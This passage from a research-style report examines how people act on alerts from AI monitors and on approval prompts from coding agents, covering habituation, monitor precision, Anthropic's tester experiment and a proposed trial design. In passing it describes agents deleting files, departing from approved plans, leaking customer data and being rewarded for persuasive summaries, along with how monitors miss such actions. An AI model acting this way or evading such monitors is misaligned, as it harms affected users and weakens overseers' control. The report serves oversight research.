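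Computer marks on suspicious areas can help people find targets, but people may then neglect unmarked areas. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* compared several ways of presenting such marks to people searching medical images. People relied too heavily on marks that appeared automatically. They missed 21% of cancers with a presentation called "confirm" and 32% with one called "interactive", with no increase in false alarms. These figures come from separate experiments, so differences between the participants may have contributed to the gap. Still, the comparison suggests that the way marks are presented can reduce misses without simply making people more suspicious. Incorrect marks led to more false alarms than no marks.

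An AI monitor makes trouble less rare in the logs that operators read. In the first table, 13% of flagged logs contain trouble, compared with 0.8% of all logs. A monitor with fewer false alarms would raise the 13% further. If the research on visual search carries over, operators would then miss less of the real trouble among the alerts. They still wouldn't see the bad runs that the monitor hadn't flagged.

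A company could also add staged incidents. Mixing 100 of them into the 568 alerts for the safer agent would make 26% of the alerts worth acting on, and would let the company measure how many staged incidents an operator catches. Airport security uses a similar method, inserting images of fake weapons into X-rays of real luggage. However, operators would have 100 more alerts to read. They might also start to assume that any alarming alert is a test, so the company would need to tell them soon after each decision whether the incident was staged.

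### Seeing the same warning again

Unlike the cry-wolf effect, habituation can happen even if a message was right every time. In practice the two often occur together. Leonard, in *Some Negative Effects of Warnings*, gives the example of roadwork signs in the United States, which often stay up after they should have come down. Drivers see them repeatedly and learn that they may mean nothing.

In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) observed habituation directly by showing people computer security warnings during functional MRI scans, which use blood flow to estimate brain activity. Activity in visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and kept falling with further repetition. The drop was much smaller for polymorphic warnings, which change their appearance each time. A second experiment that tracked mouse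 movements also found less habituation to the changing warnings.

People may need less effort to recognise something familiar, so less brain activity doesn't necessarily mean a worse decision. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) therefore also measured behaviour in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*. They first combined brain scans with eye tracking over a five-day working week. Attention to the warnings declined over the week but partly recovered between days. As before, changing the warnings' appearance reduced the decline.

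The researchers then ran a three-week field experiment in which people saw warnings about privacy permissions while installing apps on their phones. Adherence to the standard warnings fell substantially, while adherence to the changing warnings fell more slowly and was still high at the end. This is good evidence that the benefit can last three weeks, but an operator may use the same dashboard for years and could eventually get used to the variations too.

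How often people see a warning probably has a large effect on how they respond to it. Chrome's redesigned certificate warning kept its effect for months, perhaps because most people saw it only occasionally. A security analyst who gets fifty alerts a day might need a design that changes, but a support manager who gets two a month may never need one.

Changing an alert's appearance also conflicts with Nielsen's rule on consistency. Moved buttons led to slips in the Veterans Affairs experiment, so it would be safer to vary the border or the picture and leave the wording and buttons alone. Designers should also avoid varying any colour that indicates severity, because an operator could mistake a decorative red for a serious warning.

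### How security analysts cope

Analysts who watch for computer intrusions at large organisations already face the workload that AI monitors could create elsewhere. The security company Vectra AI surveyed 2,000 of them for its *2023 State of Threat Detection* report. Their teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day. The analysts said they couldn't deal with 67% of these alerts, and judged 83% to be false alarms that weren't worth their time. Vectra sells products meant to reduce this burden, and the figures are analysts' estimates, so they are better evidence of how the work feels than of how accurate the alerts are.

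*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) examines the causes of false alarms through a survey of 20 practitioners and interviews with 21. The practitioners said they had to check many alerts by hand. They attributed most of the useless ones to "benign triggers", in which the software correctly detects an activity that turns out to be legitimate. Analysts may then choose to ignore the alert. Because the software is already detecting the activity correctly, better detection may not help. The study has too few participants to establish how common this is across the industry.

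The monthly export to Northgate Data is a benign trigger, and a more sensitive monitor would have flagged it too.

A company could tell the monitor to ignore similar exports. As with an "Always allow" button, the rule should be narrow, covering only exports of this file to this recipient on the first of the month. Microsoft's "Confirm safe" button takes one click, which makes it easy to suppress alerts without considering which ones will disappear.

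Halving the number of interruptive drug-interaction alerts at the Boston hospital raised acceptance only slightly. This is a reason to limit false alarms before operators start using a monitor rather than afterward.

### What needs a better monitor

Redesigning the display doesn't change which alerts are false, so still only 13% of the safer agent's alerts will be real. The company could raise that share by setting a stricter threshold or by adding a second check that investigates each flag before a person sees it, as OpenAI does for its own research runs. Suppose the stricter threshold catches 60% of bad runs and flags 0.5% of good ones, and the second check forwards 90% of the real flags and 10% of the false ones.

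| For every 10,000 runs | Alerts | Real alerts | Precision | Bad runs that no alert reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original monitor | 568 | 72 | 13% | 8 |
| Stricter threshold | 98 | 48 | 49% | 32 |
| Original monitor and second check | 114 | 65 | 57% | 15 |

The stricter threshold quadruples the number of bad runs the monitor misses, but operators could still stop more bad runs with it. If they act on 90% of the real alerts in the shorter queue, they stop 43 bad runs. They would stop fewer with the original monitor if its longer queue led them to act on less than 60% of its real alerts. Nobody can tell which setting is better without measuring how operators respond to each.

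The second check gives higher precision and fewer misses than the stricter threshold, but only if the two checks tend to make different mistakes. If neither has access to the contract with Northgate Data, both will flag the export. Giving the second check access to contracts and job schedules would probably help more than giving it a more powerful model with the same information as the first.

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated reviewers who tire as their workload grows. In the simulation, sending reviewers every action was less safe than sending 64% to 72% of them, but Turan did not test this with people.

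A dashboard can show fewer alerts without changing the threshold by grouping those with the same cause. If an agent retries a blocked email 40 times, one alert with a count of 40 is easier to handle than 40 separate alerts. The count has to update visibly, and a retry to a new address should produce a new alert, or the grouping could hide an important change.

Presentation can also help operators decide which alerts to focus on, if the monitor has information that distinguishes them. Suppose the 568 alerts consist of 100 about new recipients, of which 60 are real, and 468 about familiar ones, of which 12 are real. Precision is still 13% overall, but it is 60% in the first group and under 3% in the second. A dashboard that lists the first group separately and shows how often its alerts have been real would let an operator find 60 of the 72 real problems by reading 100 alerts. The other 12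 would remain among the 468, where real problems are rare enough that a tired operator could easily miss them.

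## How do people act on alerts and approval requests from AI systems in use?

Researchers have begun to observe people overseeing real AI agents. Most of these studies involve programmers and coding agents, which write software, run commands and change files on the programmer's computer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled almost a million agent actions, and nearly half were for software engineering. Overseeing an agent would probably be harder for a support manager, who may not be able to read the commands it proposes as a programmer can.

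### When the tests pass and the code is wrong

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew basic Python to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent wrote correct code. In another two it made a mistake that caused the supplied tests to fail, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two its code contained a silent defect, a mistake that the tests didn't catch. Participants had to pass the tests before handing in their work, but the instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions. They could also read and edit the code, try their own inputs and question the agent.

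The tests here are comparable to an AI monitor, with a failed test and its comment corresponding to an accurate alert and a silent defect to a problem the monitor missed. People readily spotted the mistakes that the tests flagged, but they fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%).

Most of them did look for problems. The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

| Stage | Silent defects |
|---|---|
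| Present in the agent's code | 71 |
| The person did some checking beyond the required tests | 65 |
| The person checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| The check produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| The person recognised the defect | 30 |
| The person fixed it | 26 |

(People fixed two more without a targeted check, which brings the total to 28.)

One task was to add up a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't necessarily reveal this. But a charge followed by an equal refund should leave a balance of zero, and anyone who tried that would see it didn't. The biggest drop in the table is between checking something and checking the right thing. An alert might help people check the right thing by naming what nobody has tested, for example "No test includes a refund." Dissanayake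 and colleagues suggest highlighting untested requirements but didn't try it.

Confidence was a poor predictor of success. In 34 of the 43 cases where people failed to fix the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, though some of the extra time presumably went into the repair. Success rose with skill in Python, from 17% of silent defects fixed by beginners to 39% by intermediate programmers and 57% by advanced ones, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

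After three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had performed. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to do extra checks than before, but those checks led them to the defect more often. Practice may explain some of this improvement.

A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, though not for long. When a silent defect came immediately after a task with a failed test, people fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so it is only weak evidence that one success can restore an operator's trust.

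These results can't separate discrimination from bias, because the researchers don't report how often people needlessly changed correct code. The tasks were also short, and one participant said the stakes felt too low to deserve much effort.

### How experienced developers keep watch

Developers have more freedom at work to choose how they oversee an agent. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at the researchers' own technology company. The developers described setting limits before a task (such as a list of things the agent must never delete), planning the work with the agent, watching it run, and reviewing the result.

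The developers rarely watched the agent work. Most never looked at its reasoning on their own initiative, and some relied on rough signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. The researchers suspect this was because the developers had broken their work into small tasks, which the agent finished quickly. Correcting an agent partway through a task was unreliable, and one developer usually had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. On a dashboard, a button that stops an agent cleanly may therefore be more useful than one that lets the operator redirect it.

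Most of the discussion was about reviewing finished work, where developers took four shortcuts:

- They assumed that the agent had followed its plan.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the output and the agent's summary of it.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know well.

Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment shows how using tests as a shortcut can fail. Trust in unfamiliar areas is most relevant to non-experts. One developer released a feature in a programming language he had not known a month earlier, and said of the code, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." A support manager reading an agent's explanation of a database command would be in a similar position.

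The developers checked the agent's work more closely when the stakes were higher. One read every line of code for serious projects, while another let the agent "run wild" on demonstrations. The interviews don't show how many mistakes they missed in either case.

Reviewing code afterward can also miss some of what an agent did. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that an agent's actions may have effects that never appear in the code it produces. For example, an agent could write a good program but also delete a file elsewhere on the computer. Confirmation prompts are meant to catch such actions.

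### What overseers want from an interface

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops with four groups of three experts in computer science or psychology. Each expert had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 student answers, or a little under 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches that used their judgement, such as concentrating on borderline grades or on the kinds of answer where the AI tended to give too many points.

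The groups then designed their own interfaces on paper. The discussions showed that participants wanted to know exactly what they were responsible for, to see what the AI was good at and how it had reached a grade, to feel that their contribution mattered, and to discuss cases with colleagues and the AI.

Nielsen's heuristics could help a designer show how the AI reached a grade. They cover the other needs much less well, because they deal with using an interface, not with whether the job is worth doing. Faas and colleagues argue that this matters for safety too, since an overseer needs the motivation to do the job properly as well as the knowledge and power to intervene. Even with a clear screen, nobody would check 82 answers well in 20 minutes. The workshops produced ideas for interfaces, but only a further experiment would show whether any of them help people catch wrong grades.

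### What approval rates measure

AI developers have much larger data sets than these, because their products record what users click. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for approval by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%.

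Anthropic says that such a high rate suggests many users approve by reflex. They may well do so, but an approval rate, like the support manager's rejection rate, can't show whether people refused the right requests. Approving nearly everything could be the right response, because the user has usually just asked for the task, most of the commands are routine, and version control can reverse many changes to code.

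The rate also leaves out the prompts that users have switched off. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that approve certain commands in advance, and many of these rules allowed almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that 80 involved automatic approval. ("YOLO mode" is a nickname for letting an agent act without asking.) The reports can't show how often automatic approval goes wrong, because people don't report the times when nothing happens.

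Users are much more willing to reject a plan, turning down 39% of those Claude Code presents for approval. This suggests that people engage with a request when it gives them something to think about. But a user may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% figure doesn't measure how well people spot danger.

Experience changes how people supervise AI agents. Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code do everything without asking in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to stepping in when necessary.

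That interpretation is reasonable, but not all interruptions are about safety. People most often interrupted to provide missing technical information or a correction (32%), and another 17% of interruptions were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Someone who approves every step also has less need to interrupt, because the agent already stops for each approval. People who reach 750 sessions probably liked the product more than those who gave up, so the figures may partly compare different kinds of people.

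*SWE-chat* (2026) also found that users actively supervise Claude Code. In the real coding sessions it analysed, users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns but objected to or corrected its finished work after about 46% of their prompts. Waiting for the result is sensible when the result is code that is easy to change, but it is too late to correct an email once it has been sent.

People may also supervise AI agents less on tasks that are harder to supervise. Among businesses that build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% of actions on the most complex.

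### A dangerous command among routine ones

To find out whether people are careless, someone has to give them a request that they ought to refuse. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers, who used Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew that the company was evaluating them but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one confirmation prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. (Approving it did no harm, because the dangerous command never ran.)

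Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, an AI monitor that checks each action and blocks the risky ones. It blocked 937 (89%). The published figures are enough to work out how often the two agreed:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| **Monitor blocked** | 137 | 800 |
| **Monitor allowed** | 6 | 110 |

If either the monitor or the tester could have stopped the command, together they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 (89.6%), about half a percentage point more than the monitor alone.

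Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop fits the research on habituation, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous commands appeared, and testers who clicked through quickly would have reached their fiftieth prompt sooner. Even the early refusal rate is very low, so fatigue can't be the main reason testers refused so few dangerous commands.

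The experiment probably makes people look more careless than they are at work. The testers had no projects of their own to lose, and people in laboratory studies of browser warnings also took risks because they felt safe. Anthropic doesn't report how often testers refused harmless commands, so it's unclear how well they could tell harmful commands from harmless ones. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to make auto mode the default. But these effects would have to be very large for the true hit rate to be acceptable when the measured rate was 13.6%.

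Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves and may have chosen differently for different kinds of work.

The monitor also makes mistakes. Anthropic's earlier post describes two stages, a quick check of each action and a more careful check of anything the first one flags. The quick check alone flagged 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff and missed 6.6% of the dangerous actions in a separate set. Adding the careful check reduced false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The 17% figure is based on only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In each case, an employee had refused the action or a later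 review had flagged it, so the set leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor detected that an action was dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. A user might say "Clean up the PR", meaning tidy a proposed change to the code, and the monitor would treat this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Because users know best what they meant, a prompt could read "Did you want the agent to overwrite the project's history?" instead of "Is this command safe?"

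### What the prompts leave out

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval prompts in released products show a raw command on a single line, and that some describe the request only as "this action". Previews of file changes are more informative, but products usually show them only for edits.

Uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of the 290 reports of mishandled files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a request to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but, if approved, runs whatever instructions the file contains. A designer following Nielsen's rule on familiar language would write "Run the set-up program", which is easier to read but no more informative. The software could warn "This program will delete your project folder" only if it first inspected the file or ran it somewhere safe.

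Anthropic's experiment changed the command in the prompt but kept the prompt's design the same, so it can't show whether testers would have refused dangerous commands more often if each prompt had plainly explained what the command would do. None of these studies of people and agents compared an alert that follows Nielsen's heuristics with one that breaks them.

### Do explanations help people reject wrong output?

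An alert could also explain why the agent acted or state how confident the monitor is. In their review of earlier research, Dhanorkar and colleagues cite mixed findings. In one study, counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have led the AI to a different answer, improved people's decisions. In another, people relied less on wrong answers when the AI expressed uncertainty in words. Other researchers warn that readers misinterpret explanations because of their own biases or superficial features of the text, and that information from an AI system can mislead people and make automation bias worse. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* adds that people rarely study explanations closely and may settle on the AI's view before forming their own.

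Part of the difficulty is that "better decisions" can mean several things. Suppose an AI system produces 100 outputs, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong, and a persuasive explanation makes people readier to accept all of them:

| | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanation | 64 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 74 |
| With explanation | 76 of 80 | 5 of 20 | 81 |

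In this invented example, accuracy rises by seven points, but people catch only half as many errors as before. If a study reported only accuracy, the explanation would appear successful, even though it would be a failure for an operator whose main job is to catch a rare leak.

An explanation can help by giving the operator something to check. A confidence score, like the likelihood figure in the support alert, helps the operator tell right outputs from wrong ones only if the score differs between them. A developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed said the agent was wrong about its own reasons roughly 10% of the time, and sounded just as confident when it was wrong.

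Explanations can mislead an AI monitor too. Anthropic removes the agent's messages from what its monitor reads, so that they can't persuade the monitor to allow a bad action. On a test set of unauthorised actions, the monitor did worse when it could see both those messages and the results of the agent's earlier steps. This is only indirect evidence about people, but it is a reason to show an operator what the agent did and what the user asked for before showing the agent's justification.

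### How far the wallet results carry over

Qin and Duan's redesigned wallet screen improved discrimination in an experiment where its labels were correct. Whether an AI monitor's alert could do the same depends on several differences between the two.

A wallet request is a single item with a few fixed details that fit easily into a sentence. An alert about an agent may have to condense hundreds of steps, and the summary can leave out the step that matters. This difference weakens the comparison considerably for alerts about long tasks, but it matters much less for a prompt about one action. The support agent's held email, for example, has a recipient and an attachment, which are as easy to state as the details of a payment.

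Operators may also find out late, or never, how an agent actually behaved. A wallet owner can usually see that money has gone, whereas a company may never learn that a supplier misused its customer data. This casts little doubt on the immediate benefit of a clearer screen, because Qin and Duan measured decisions within one short experiment, but operators may not keep improving. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed nearly twice as many silent defects after they had seen their earlier results, and operators who never find out what happened can't learn in this way. Their company would also struggle to calculate how often its past alerts were real.

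The biggest difference is that an AI model that can make mistakes may write the explanation, whereas Qin and Duan's system used fixed templates. If operators trust a false explanation as much as many wallet users seemed to trust the coloured labels, a better-written alert could make them more likely to let real problems through. The wallet results don't show how often this would happen.

Finally, an operator often doesn't bear the loss. If the support manager releases the file, the harm falls on the customers whose addresses leak. Qin and Duan's participants had no money at stake either, so in this respect their experiment is closer to the manager's situation than to ordinary wallet use, where people protect their own money. Unlike the participants, though, the manager may face problems for being cautious, since holding the email could delay other work and annoy a supplier.

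### Can approval prompts carry oversight?

If people refuse so few dangerous commands, perhaps companies shouldn't rely on confirmation prompts at all. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that current approaches to oversight wear down the abilities that oversight requires. The person who approves an action is usually the user who wants the task finished, so they have a reason to say yes. They have to judge each step as an expert would, while the agent produces more material than they can read. The more work the agent does, the less they practice doing it themselves. Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983. Operators lose their skills when a machine does the routine work, but they still have to take over in the rare cases that need the most skill.

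The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approval to train or evaluate their models. If tired operators approve whatever reads smoothly, training could reward agents for writing confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make the operators' job even harder.

The decline among Anthropic's testers fits the claim that repeated prompts tire people within a session. The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is weaker. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people who often used agents were no worse at fixing silent defects than people who seldom did, though with 36 participants the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. The feedback loop is a plausible hypothesis, but the paper doesn't measure it.

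The paper accepts that better tools and explanations are necessary, but argues that they won't solve the problem alone, because an interface can't relieve the fatigue of a long shift or give operators expertise they lack. It recommends that operators sometimes record their own judgement before they see the agent's recommendation. It also recommends that companies rotate staff, group related actions into a single review, and avoid letting people approve requests if they benefit from approving them. The paper notes that people may dislike designs that make them think harder. A company that chooses its alerts by user satisfaction could therefore reject effective ones.

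Another response is to still ask people for approval, but about fewer and more important things, such as plans. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* lists plan review as one of the ways to reduce interruptions. It also suits how developers already work. Some of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed put a lot of effort into plans to avoid repairing code later. Users' readiness to reject plans is also encouraging.

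But an agent can depart from a plan after a person has approved it. The support agent might get approval for a plan to send Northgate Data this month's survey file, then attach the full customer database. Approving the plan would protect the customers only if a monitor compared each action with the plan and raised an alert when they didn't match.

Requesting approval only for irreversible actions would cut the number of prompts. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of agents' actions on its platform are irreversible. At that rate, a task with 500 actions would produce about four prompts instead of 500. The estimate is rough, because a Claude model classified each action without seeing the rest of the task. A monitor would still have to watch the whole sequence for harm that builds up gradually.

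Fewer prompts should reduce fatigue, but Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session, so four prompts that each show a line of code could still fail. The prompts would probably work better if they stated the consequence and included a question the operator can answer, such as whether Northgate Data is supposed to have customers' home addresses.

Anthropic has handed most approval decisions to a monitor. In August 2026 it made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. When the monitor blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval. Anthropic still recommends manual review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

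This arrangement replaces a stream of mostly harmless requests with a few that a monitor has flagged as suspicious. People may pay more attention to those, or they may be so used to the monitor handling everything that they approve them without checking. The experiment with 1,053 testers can't show which, because its dangerous command appeared without any warning that a monitor had flagged it.

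## How could one test whether the heuristics improve decisions about AI alerts?

The most direct test would be to fix an alert using the heuristics, give the old version to some operators and the new version to others, and see which group makes better decisions. Nobody seems to have run this test with alerts from an AI monitor.

### The design

Researchers would first collect incidents that a monitor flagged, such as the support agent's export of customer records, and establish what happened in each. Usability specialists who know AI agents would then evaluate the monitor's ordinary alert against the ten heuristics, and designers would fix the problems they found. Three teams should do this separately, with some operators seeing each team's version, because a test of a single revised alert might only measure one designer's skill.

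Each operator would handle 160 alerts for an invented company. For each one they would let the agent carry on, put the action on hold, block it, or stop the agent altogether. Researchers would randomly assign every operator to one of three versions:

| Version | Facts | Presentation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Those in the monitor's record | Original |
| Repaired | The same | Repaired |
| Ordinary with extra facts | The same, plus those the evaluators found missing | Original |

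The first two versions must contain the same facts. If only the repaired alert named the recipient of an email, the name might explain better decisions, rather than the design. But evaluators will often ask for facts that the alert lacks, such as whether a contract covers the export. The third version adds these facts without improving the layout, to show how much the extra information helps on its own. The Veterans Affairs experiment couldn't show this because it changed layout and information together. A fourth version, with both the repairs and the extra facts, would show whether the two changes work better together, but it would require more operators.

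Half the operators would have a monitor with a precision of 12.5% (20 real incidents in 160 alerts) and half a monitor with a precision of 50% (80 in 160). Both groups would see the same 100 alerts, 20 real and 80 harmless, and only these would be used to compare the two monitors. The other 60 alerts would all be harmless for the first group and all real for the second.

The researchers would recruit both experts, such as engineers who run agents, and non-experts, such as support managers, and randomise each group separately. The wallet experiment tested mostly experienced users, so it did not show whether beginners would benefit.

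### Controls

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng et al., 2026) used a similar design to test AI models that check other models' work. Five models judged restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the customer's requirements. The researchers kept the recommendation and the evidence fixed and varied the account of how an assistant had reached its choice. In the most elaborate account, the assistant falsely claimed to have verified the requirement that the recommendation broke. The models caught over 99% of the bad recommendations whichever account they saw. But as the accounts became more detailed, one model's false-alarm rate rose from 58% to 96%. People may react differently, but the result shows why an experiment on alerts has to count false alarms.

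Some explanations in the alerts should also be wrong. Suppose each alert states whether anyone asked for the agent's action, and that statement is false and misleading in 4 of the 20 real incidents and 16 of the 80 harmless ones. Operators could check the statement by opening the access log. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, argue that tests of human oversight should check whether people do better than they would by deferring to the AI. Here, checking is useful only if operators do better than someone who believed every explanation, who would have a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%.

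Real trouble must be rare for at least some operators in the test, because people miss more of what they seldom see. A rate of 12.5% is still high for many workplaces, but it is far lower than in the wallet experiment, where a third of requests were dangerous. Results from the 50% group can't show whether people respond to the monitor's reliability or to how common trouble is, because a more precise monitor changes both, though a company that buys a better monitor gets both effects anyway.

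The experiment also has to last long enough for operators to become habituated to the alerts. Two sessions of 80 alerts each should be enough, since Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands after about 50 prompts. Operators would answer customers' messages between alerts, and their pay would fall both when they missed a real problem and when they interrupted harmless work.

In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of computer advice and found that only 51 dealt with how people change with repeated exposure. They also show that randomising each decision separately can bias the results, because what an operator learns from one alert affects how they handle the next. Each operator should therefore keep the same version of the alerts throughout the test.

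To measure habituation, an extra group could switch from the ordinary alert to the repaired one for the last 40 alerts. Suppose operators in this final stretch stop 60% of real trouble with the ordinary alert, 66% if they have had the repaired alert all along, and 75% if they have just switched to it. The repaired alert's immediate effect is then 15 points, and habituation has since reduced it by 9. A shorter experiment would have found the 15-point gain but missed the later decline.

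### What to measure

The main outcomes are d', which measures how well operators tell real trouble from harmless behaviour, and c, which measures how readily they intervene. But d' has a weakness. Its formula assumes that real incidents vary as much in how bad they look as harmless ones do. In *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019) found that airport screeners' d' fell when they followed instructions to flag bags more readily. An alert that only made operators more cautious could therefore make them look like worse judges. The researchers recommend also reporting

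dₐ = √(2 ÷ (1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false-alarm rate)]

with s set to 0.5, which means that impressions from real targets are twice as spread out as those from harmless bags. Better still, operators could rate their confidence after each decision. Researchers can treat each level of confidence as a different cut-off and plot the whole trade-off between hits and false alarms. Confidence shouldn't count as an outcome in itself, though, since it was a poor guide to success in the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues.

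The researchers would also record how long operators take to act and whether they choose the right action. A panel that hasn't seen the alert designs would decide in advance which actions are right for each incident. An operator who stops the agent when blocking one email would have been enough has correctly detected a problem but still made a poor decision.

The cost of extra false alarms depends on how the operator responds to them. Suppose a new alert design raises hits from 70% to 80% and false alarms from 20% to 35%. Over 160 alerts, 20 of which are real incidents, the operator prevents two more leaks but interrupts harmless work 21 more times. With the costs used earlier, the two leaks would have cost $40,000. The extra interruptions cost $2,100 if the operator puts emails on hold, or $105,000 if the operator shuts down the agent.

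### What the results would mean

These invented results show how the main possibilities would differ. All but the last row are for the monitor with low precision.

| Result | Hits | False alarms | d' | dₐ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alert | 70% | 20% | 1.4 | 1.2 | +0.16 |
| Repaired alert, if the heuristics help | 80% | 15% | 1.9 | 1.7 | +0.10 |
| Repaired alert, if it only adds caution | 80% | 35% | 1.2 | 1.3 | −0.23 |
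| Repaired alert, if people believe whatever it says | 80% | 20% | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Ordinary alert, high precision | 85% | 15% | 2.1 | 2.0 | 0 |

The results would clearly support the heuristics if hits rose, false alarms didn't, and operators chose the right action more often. The benefit should also last into the second session and appear in the incidents with wrong explanations. That last condition matters because believing every explanation also raises d' as long as most explanations are right, but it would make an operator miss all four real incidents with a falsely reassuring explanation.

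If hits and false alarms both rose while d' and dₐ barely changed, the repair would only have made people more cautious. A stricter rule about when to intervene could probably do the same.

Precision would matter more if the repaired alert left operators with the poor monitor near 70% and 20%, while those with the good monitor did much better even with the ordinary alert. But the comparison depends on how large each change is. Raising precision from 12.5% to 50% could take months of engineering, and repairing the alert perhaps a week, so the company should also compare how much work each improvement takes. It would also have to check that the more precise monitor didn't miss more real problems.

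Better decisions with the repaired alert still wouldn't prove that the heuristics caused the improvement. Designers who spent the same time on the alert without the list might have done as well, and Cockton and Woolrych suspected that their analysts found the serious problems through common sense. To test this, another group of operators could use an alert revised by designers who worked without the list.

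### How many operators?

Suppose the researchers want to detect a rise in hits from 70% to 80%. They choose a 5% significance level, so if the designs were equally good there would be a 5% chance of wrongly finding a difference. They also want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. If all decisions were independent, the number of real incidents needed for each version would be

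n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.2) ÷ (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 290

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The second bracket measures how much hits and misses vary by chance, and the last term is the difference to detect. Because that difference is squared, detecting a rise half as large takes roughly four times as many decisions.

Decisions by the same operator aren't independent, since a careful person tends to be careful every time. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures this on a scale from 0, where knowing who made a decision tells us nothing about it, to 1, where each operator always does the same thing. The usual correction multiplies the sample by the design effect:

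design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

With m = 20 real incidents per operator and an ICC of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. The researchers then need 290 × 2.9, or about 840 decisions, so they need 43 operators making 20 each. At 12.5% precision, an operator has to judge 160 alerts to see 20 real incidents. If each alert takes 53 seconds, about as long as a request in the wallet experiment, that is nearly two and a half hours of work.

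The ICC of 0.1 is a guess. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most values between 0 and 0.20, though these are for students taught in the same group and not for repeated decisions by one person. The number of operators depends heavily on it:

| ICC | Design effect | Operators for each version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.95 | 29 |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 43 |
| 0.2 | 4.8 | 70 |

Showing each operator more alerts only slightly reduces the number of operators needed. With an ICC of 0.1, doubling the session to 320 alerts would lower that number from 43 to 36.

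Each combination of alert version, precision level and kind of operator needs 43 operators. Three versions, two levels and two kinds make 12 combinations, which need 516 operators in total. Testing whether the repair helps 10 points more with one monitor than with the other would take about twice as many operators in each combination. A smaller first experiment could test only non-experts with the ordinary and repaired alerts at low precision, which needs 86 people.

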